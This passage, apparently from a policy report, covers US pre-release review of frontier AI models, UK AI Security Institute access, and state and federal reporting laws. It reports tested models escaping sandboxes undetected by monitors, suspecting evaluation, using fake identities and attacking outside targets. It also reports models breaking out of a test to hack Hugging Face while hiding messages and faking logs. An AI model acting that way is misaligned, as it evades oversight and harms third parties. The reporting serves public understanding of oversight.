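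The NSA may therefore want to use the same dangerous skills that it reviews new models for. Its experience helps the review, since people who break into networks for a living can recognise when a model does it well. But a company that submits a model for testing may not want the agency to use it in operations, and Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Defense Department over the company's limits on military uses. The order partly anticipates this concern by allowing conditions on how the government uses a model during the access period, but the conditions themselves are in the unpublished framework.

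### Which companies take part

No official list of participants is public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, and the White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Forlini, citing unnamed sources, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the meeting of 4 August. Mitchell reports that Google also attended.

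The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names the six large companies on these lists as participants in the process. They probably were taking part in the discussions, but this does not show that each has agreed to submit its models. According to Axios, many companies with less advanced systems were likely to fall outside the framework.

The evidence is firmer for one model. According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber before launching it. The statement is Google's own account and predates the finished framework, so it shows that Google was willing to share a model early, but not that it had joined the scheme.

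### Trusted partners

The order gives two purposes for letting trusted partners use a covered model early: to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A company that runs a payment network could use the model to find flaws in its own software and fix them before attackers get the same tool. The government and the developer are supposed to choose the partners together.

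In two cases from the summer, before the framework was finished, selected partners got access first. When the government eased its restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5, access returned first to organisations that federal agencies had designated as trusted partners. The non-profit group Protect Democracy, which sued over the review, states in its *Complaint* (2026) that neither the organisations' names nor the criteria for choosing them are public. OpenAI described the first users of GPT-5.6 as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This suggests that OpenAI told officials the partners' names, but it doesn't show who chose them.

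A place on the list is valuable because a partner can fix its systems before its competitors can, and may build products on a model they cannot yet buy. The Center for American Progress describes an extreme hypothetical abuse, in which the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denies it to the Democratic National Committee. It doesn't allege that anything like this has happened. Publishing the partners' names would make such favouritism easier to detect, but would also reveal to foreign intelligence services which organisations have access to an unreleased model.

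### Secrecy and the lawsuit

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and it does not require anyone to publish the framework. The White House official told Axios that the details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), three sources said only the companies in the process would receive the details. TechRadar reports that the White House argues parts of the evaluation legitimately need to be secret. That argument is persuasive for test questions and thresholds, but less so for the procedure for applying as a company or qualifying as a partner.

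Secrecy may also reduce what the government learns. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms outside the briefings would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Republican senator Ted Budd had already written to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June about the reported halt to CAISI's publications, which he discussed alongside the new order (Budd, 2026). Semafor's sources said that officials planned a public event in August to promote the framework, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished.

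On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and lists the grounds on which agencies may refuse. It sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It also asked for the terms for companies, the participants' identities and the scheme's legal authority, but said it did not want classified benchmarks or thresholds. The cyber director's office answered that it would need more than 20 days. According to Protect Democracy, the Treasury and the Bureau missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request.

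Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington on 1 September. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the judge to order faster handling of its request for records. In the complaint, the group argued that new models were passing through the review every few weeks, so records released at the usual pace would be out of date. It made that claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes without direct knowledge, so the claim does not prove that models were going through the review.

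By mid-September the government had sent Protect Democracy 132 pages. Marcus (2026), who received copies, described the framework in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* as "very partly" revealed. In a joint filing with the government on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the documents naming trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws under another part of the order.

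On 30 October the government refused, in a letter written for all four agencies, to release any of 30 records totaling 60 pages. It said it could not separate out any part for release, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the copy of the letter that Protect Democracy posted. The news site The Information also obtained the letter from the group, and its article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

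The government withheld the framework under three exemptions. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice. The use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain a classified passage that the official overlooked. The use of Exemption 5 can also be challenged, because courts generally don't let agencies use it to withhold a finished policy they are applying. The government could answer that the version of 31 July was still a draft, which is how Forlini's sources described the text companies saw four days later.

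The list of withheld records also includes a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. The government's description mentions a discussion of "authorities" between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Lawyers had evidently considered legal authority before Trump signed, but their answer is withheld.

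After a refusal of this kind, the requester can continue the lawsuit and contest each exemption. The judge can read the documents privately and order the release of any that do not qualify for an exemption. The framework was still secret in early November.

### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

On paper the review is voluntary. The order rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it sets no penalty for companies that don't take part. The online law journal Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order, because that would have required authority from a statute and the order cites none. Courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose one.

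Defenders can also separate the review from the events of June 2026, when a Commerce Department action led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That action rested on export controls, an older power that doesn't depend on the review. Leading companies helped shape the framework, and it doesn't cover open models or less advanced developers. BGR considers a voluntary framework a workable starting point, even if some people object to the 30 days.

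Critics answer that a company has to consider everything the government can do to it under any law. The export-control directive came ten days after the signing. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the directive led to a worldwide suspension within 90 minutes and was the first use of that authority to control access to an AI model. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it argues that the steps work together, because a company that has just seen a rival lose its product will hardly feel free to refuse a request.

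The criticism comes from people with quite different politics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, recalls that its author called the order a de facto preapproval regime at the signing, and says that events in June proved this correct. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, used the phrase "de facto licensing" in his comments to Semafor. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that people outside the process cannot learn the criteria or the reasons for a decision. This range of views makes the criticism hard to dismiss as partisan, but the critics are mostly interpreting the same few events. Two of the longer statements are also by the same author, Conner, who covered the subject for the Center for American Progress and then again in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site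 Lawfare.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* welcomes the possibility, which worries the critics, that a later Congress could keep the government's benchmark for dangerous capability and make the review compulsory. It reads the disclaimer as a real rejection of licensing, but observes that a workable mandatory system would need such a benchmark.

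The critics are right about the pressure, at least for the leading companies. Anthropic's case showed that the government could get a released model off the market, and OpenAI's case showed that a request could be enough to change a launch. Both cases show how much leverage the government has, but they came before the framework was finished, so they reveal little about how the review itself works. The leverage is greatest when a company is about to release a model, so the company has a strong reason to show officials the model in the last weeks before release and a much weaker reason to tell them about it during training.

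The claim that the review is voluntary would be much stronger if a leading company released a covered model without submitting it and the government did nothing. Neither side cites such a case in its published arguments, and outsiders might not recognise one because the threshold is classified.

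## Access for the UK institute and other allied governments

The US government also influences which foreign governments see an American model early. Britain is the best placed of them, and its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested many such models before release. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so each test needs the company's consent. In September 2026 it turned out that a test could also need the US government's consent.

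### The promises of 2023

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. At the end of the summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that leading AI companies had agreed to let governments test their new models before release. This was a political commitment with no deadlines or penalties. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations to the same month.

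Within six months, there were complaints that companies were not keeping their word. Politico reported in April 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test the models they were about to launch. Anthropic had already launched its Claude 3 models without such a test. Only London-based Google DeepMind had allowed something close to pre-release testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a good idea but very hard to put into practice.

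The complaint soon stopped applying to Anthropic. In June 2024 the company announced that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, and the joint tests with the American institute followed that autumn. By September 2026 early testing was so routine that the press reported on a single model that had missed it.

### What the institute has tested since

In September 2025, OpenAI described a long collaboration with UK AISI. The institute began in May to attack the safeguards that keep OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototype safeguards and versions of its models without safeguards, and received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The work began seven to eleven weeks before ChatGPT Agent's launch on 17 July, but the testers may have had the finished product for much less time.

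In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview. As part of this work, it simulated an AI company in which a model assists with safety research, and checked whether pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage that research. Such a test can show how a model might behave inside Anthropic, but it does not show the British government how the company's staff are using it.

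The institute also tested Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into from start to finish. On 13 May it published results for a newer version than it had first tested. This version completed a range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. *Cyber lack of security and AI governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the gap between the early and final versions as substantial. Officials who relied on the first test would therefore have underestimated the model, through no fault of the testers.

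A third case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Before the release, UK AISI tested whether the model, when asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, would attack outside targets that nobody had told it to attack. Another language model simulated the whole scenario, so no real system was at risk, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unsanctioned attacks more often than the earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute published these results on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

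The length of access is usually unreported. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, places the GPT-6 Astra test in the week of the model's release. Taken literally, that would have given the testers about three days, but the wording is loose and they may have started earlier. In a comparable test outside government, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 over a network connection (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

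### Mythos 5.1 and the US-first request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organisations at the start of September 2026, and the Financial Times reported that the company had not submitted the model to UK AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays the newspaper's account, based on unnamed sources, that the decision worried people in the British government and at the institute.

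Anthropic's announcement said that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. It did not explain why the institute was not among the first. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) pointed to the institute's July finding that the earlier Mythos 5 had used fake identities during a cyber test. Anthropic never linted that finding to the institute's lack of access. A reader could still suspect that the company was avoiding the institute's scrutiny, but a better explanation appeared two weeks later.

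On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also takes part in the US review of covered models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The press did not name the officials who gave either government's account, but the two accounts agreed.

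A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason, "they're American companies", and said the policy had applied to every new frontier model. If so, the policy was in place before it was reported, which would explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. The policy is also consistent with the institute's early test of GPT-6 Astra if American testers had finished with that model first. Neither government has confirmed that order of events.

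The security argument has some force. Each additional group with access to a dangerous model is another way it could leak, and a country that patches its networks first is safer if the model does leak. But the institute wanted access so it could look for faults in the model, and finding them early would have helped American users too. British networks also run much of the same software as American ones, so delaying Britain's access leaves an ally exposed for longer.

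Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but the company declined to comment. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Two days before the Politico story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these as further models that the institute would not get to test. Neither company confirmed this, and the evidence is weaker than it is for Mythos 5.1.

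The British government avoided a public quarrel. The Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", according to Jones. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model. Privately, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied to reverse the decision.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the lobbying had worked and the White House had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, repeats the report and adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) also cites the Telegraph, and lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could see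 again. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the request may have been broader than it first appeared, or the Telegraph may have been describing the institute's access in general.

### When the institute had Mythos 5.2

Better evidence that access resumed came from the institute itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on the institute's tests of models before deployment. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that one of those models was a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. Only Anthropic could have supplied that version.

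The date on which the institute received Mythos 5.2 is not public, but other dates narrow it down. A testable version existed by 23 September, when METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early snapshot. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, so the institute's pre-deployment tests must have begun by then. If Anthropic withheld the model until the Telegraph's report of 11 October, the institute had at most 29 days with it. It could have had longer if the White House changed its mind some days before the report, or if American testers had already cleared the model under the old policy.

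In the test that drew the most attention, the institute told models to escape from a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program can reach. A second AI system monitored their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.45 × 0.36).

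In 96 percent of the runs in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 also considered whether it was being evaluated. This limits what any government can learn from early access, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it will with customers.

The newest model the institute had tested, code-named DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts. The institute did not disclose who made it. The code name suggests a confidentiality agreement and perhaps a model that is still unreleased, though a company could have other reasons to stay anonymous. Either way, British officials have test results for a model that outsiders cannot identify.

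OpenAI also continued to cooperate. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a model released in November, again tested with its cyber safeguards disabled. The test range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network in which the designers deliberately left no way in, but both models found one. It is unclear from the abstract whether GPT-6.2 Astra was tested before its release, so the tests are good evidence of OpenAI's cooperation but weaker evidence of early access.

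### Two consents

The UK institute may be unable to test an American model because the company refuses, as several did in the institute's first months, or because the US government objects even though the company is willing. Britain has no legal remedy in either case, although it can offer the company useful findings and lobby the White House.

The US government can shut the institute out without forbidding anything, just by testing a model first. In the earlier example, Northlight gives its model Heron to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, and American officials have it for the 30 days before the partners do. If the British testers must wait for the Americans to finish, they can start on 1 October and have 31 days before the public release. If Northlight shortens the partners' period to a week, the testers have seven days, less than METR had for Mythos 5.1. If it releases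 Heron to everyone as soon as the American review ends, they have no time to test it before release.

Politico and Reuters describe a request, while Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing. Companies had reason to comply even if it was only a request. The export controls of June had barred Anthropic from giving its latest models to any foreign national, which on its face includes the staff of a British government laboratory. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that ignored the request about Britain would have risked a formal order, and complying hurt mainly the British.

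This also limits the value of the October reversal. The White House changed its position after a minister lobbied it, and neither government has published an agreement that would prevent another change. Britain may receive some American findings through the NSA's long partnership with its British counterpart, GCHQ, but the public record does not show whether they include tests of unreleased models.

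### Allies with smaller institutes

Japan set up an AI safety institute in February 2024. Canada followed that November, with a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, which is less than UK AISI receives in a single year. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the Japanese institute in October 2025, but cooperating on how to evaluate models does not require the company to share an unreleased one. Neither institute is known to have tested an unreleased American frontier model, but the evidence is thin, and confidential tests would leave no public trace.

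The international network of such institutes held its first joint exercise in November 2024, and it illustrates what smaller members can do without special access. The testers used Llama 3.1, whose parameters Meta had published four months earlier, so any government with enough hardware could have run the same tests. The exercise gave the participants practice in comparing their methods, but it could not give them information about unreleased models.

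Canada's reaction to Mythos shows how a government responds when it learns about a dangerous model with little preparation. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings over fears that someone could use the model to attack the financial system. Jones recalls that François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's finance minister, called it "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers". His remark does not show whether Canadian officials had heard anything about the model before Anthropic's announcement.

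The American review has not given these countries a clear route to access. When the White House went through its framework with companies in August, Axios found that allied governments did not know how it would work. It was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment on the question, and Britain did not respond.

The British institute's publications are among the best independent evidence available to most allies about new American models, but they usually come too late to serve as a warning. A Canadian or Japanese official who relied on them would have read about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks 25 days after the model's release, and about Mythos 5.2's sandbox escapes 23 days after Anthropic announced the model.

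## US laws that require companies to report

The tests described so far depend on what companies agree to share. A reporting law requires companies to report the facts it lists. The federal government had a reporting requirement for about a year, until January 2025. California has had one since January 2026, and New York's is due to start in January 2027.

### The federal duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden created the federal duty in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets a president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. The order's text, available in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, told the commerce secretary to require information from companies that were developing large general-purpose models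 or intended to. They had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a model's dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, would have been just over that threshold at 1.2 × 10²⁶.

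Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster at the order's threshold could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At half that speed, it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days, so officials with a list of such clusters would have known where the next frontier models could come from.

Companies had to report planned training runs, so the government could learn about a model before there was anything to test. They also had to report who held the model's parameters, which the announced terms of CAISI's agreements do not cover. They did not have to report what they would do with a finished model, such as whether they would use it in their own research.

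In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly. Companies would have told the bureau about any qualifying training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months, and answered its follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau never finalized the rule.

There is little evidence of what companies filed. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used the act to compel developers to report, especially on their safety tests, but it did not name the companies or give the number of reports. The act lets companies request confidential treatment for their filings, and the government has not published them. Few models finished by that time could have crossed the threshold. Meta put the training compute of its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,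 well under half the threshold. Much of what the department received was therefore probably about clusters and planned runs.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Another president could use the same act again, but *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that agencies would need new authority from Congress to approve or block AI models. A duty to report demands less and may not need a new law, but if it is created by order, the next president can quickly revoke it.

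### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts the computation used in later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model above that threshold. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has more duties.

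Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents and publish basic information about new models, although CalMatters (2025), a California news site, described the law as targeting only companies with that much revenue. But the law's penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so smaller companies have much less reason to fear breaking the rules.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the security of unreleased parameters and the risks of internal use. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

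"Deploy" means making a model available to outsiders for use. A limited release to partners counts, but internal use and access for outside evaluators do not. If Northlight, Heron's developer, gives the model to its partners on 1 October, it must publish the summary by that day, a month before the public release. Officials who relied on published documents would learn nothing about Heron's months of internal use until those months were over.

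For that period, the law requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They send it through a confidential channel every three months, unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. If Northlight's staff start using Heron on 1 July and the company's next summary is due on 30 September, the office hears about the risks three months after the staff get the model and one day before the partners get it.

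The law does not list what a summary must contain, so a company need not name the model, give its training compute or attach test results. It also has considerable freedom to decide what to assess. Northlight could write only that it had found no catastrophic risk, and the office would learn little about Heron's abilities. But Northlight could not lawfully write this after finding that Heron could shut down a power grid, because the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. No such ban applies when a company leaves a topic out of an informal conversation with CAISI, so even a summary with little detail has some legal force.

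The schedule also suits slow developments better than sudden ones. In August 2026 OpenAI chose to announce that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). SB 53 calls for written updates "as appropriate" but sets no deadline for reporting that an unreleased model has become dangerous.

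### Which incidents companies must report

SB 53 does set deadlines for "critical safety incidents". A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering one to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Four kinds of event count:

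- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception do not count.

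These definitions leave out some events a national security agency would most want to know about. If a foreign spy copied all of Heron's parameters, Northlight would have to report the theft under the first item only if it led to death or injury. Late amendments narrowed the definition to actual harm, according to a September 2025 analysis by California Assembly staff. The amendments also made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

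### What California has received

The Office of Emergency Services has set up a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office has not published a count of either. From January 2027 it must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form, but the act does not require a similar report on the summaries. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law had then been in effect for more than seven months, and companies on the standard schedule should have sent at least two summaries.

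More is known about an incident that OpenAI did not have to report. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, still-unreleased model, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", according to Mission Local, another San Francisco news outlet.

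Snow's reading is plausible but open to challenge. Nobody died, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so only the item on deception could apply. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would exclude this one. But the exception in the text covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing cyber skills. Later in August METR, the American evaluator, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. The office could still answer that the episode did not show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe on the law's scale. A law meant to give officials early warning should make it clearer whether a case like this must be reported.

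Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and these incidents did not trigger the law either. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The state may learn more from this investigation than it has from any filing, since his office can subpoena documents.

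Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. His claim is hard to test, and he had a political interest in it because he was running for Congress at the time. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, which could have given the state a source of information other than the companies.

Newsom has since moved in the same direction. On 18 November he announced recommendations that resulted from the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September. They would widen incident reporting and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.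 Testing during training would give California knowledge that no American government now gets by law, but the recommendations aren't yet binding. Eight days earlier, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, reached a similar view on incidents. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and says that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

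### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law and removed the ban.

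The two state laws now share much of their wording. Both apply a revenue test to large developers, define catastrophe by a single incident, and generally require actual harm before an incident counts, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum think tank. Hochul's announcement set out the main differences in New York's act. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, and the reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies have not yet had to file anything under it.

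| | Executive Order 14110 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2023 to January 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Trigger | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's |
| Stage of the model's life | From planned training onwards | Internal use and release; incidents at any stage | Release; incidents at any stage |
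| Content | Training plans, protection of parameters, test results | Summaries of internal-use risk, incidents, published safety documents | Incidents, published safety documents |
| Deadline for incidents | None in the order | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
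| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful refusal, under the 1950 act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under New York's shorter deadline, officials would learn of an incident up to 12 days sooner than under California's standard one. The shorter deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case if New York's officials had read their definition as California's did. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law based on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

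### From the states to national agencies

SB 53 allows, but does not require, California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity or national security.

This permission covers incident reports and reports from company employees, but it does not mention the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, the filings most likely to concern an unreleased model. The office must restrict those summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know". A lawyer could argue that an NSA analyst has such a need, but the act provides no clear way to send the analyst a copy. No public evidence shows that CAISI or the NSA has received anything filed under SB 53.

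The act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell a federal authority directly that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for this or forbid it by contract. A national agency could learn about an unreleased model this way even if neither the company nor the state wanted to share the information, but only from someone who was already alarmed and willing to take a personal risk.

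State filings are therefore a poor substitute for a federal reporting requirement. A federal agency could use them to learn which models are in training only if the company had assessed the risk, its summary described the model, and California found a lawful way to share the summary.

### Three federal proposals

By December 2026 members of Congress had made three substantial proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. The proposals differ in how early the government would learn about a model and from whom.

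The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill in July. The original version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version. The new version relies on private verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. National officials would gain regular outside assessments of the leading companies, which they do not get by law today. Without a common standard, they might struggle to compare different auditors' findings.

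The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, whose definition of an incident did not require actual harm. If a federal law kept that definition, companies might have to report an escape like the one at OpenAI even when nobody was hurt. But FPF points out that the draft also dropped the scenario in which a model deceives its developer.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Companies could no longer wait until after a launch to talk to the government, and officials would have an assessment of every covered model that went on sale. Hashim and colleagues say the act would formalise the administration's current approach. But the approval requirement applies to release, so a company that kept its best model for its own researchers would have less reason to apply.

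The SAFE AI Act would close that gap. This discussion draft, from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or externally. In the Heron example, the evaluators would see the model before Northlight's staff start working with it on 1 July, rather than a few weeks before the partners get it in October. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could hardly enforce such limits without knowing about training runs in advance, so the draft would restore the kind of knowledge that Executive Order 14110 sought and add the government's own tests.

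None of this will happen soon. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it in February 2027, evaluators might not arrive until August 2028. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The government will learn more from those audits only if officials can read them.

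### Cost, secrecy and pre-emption

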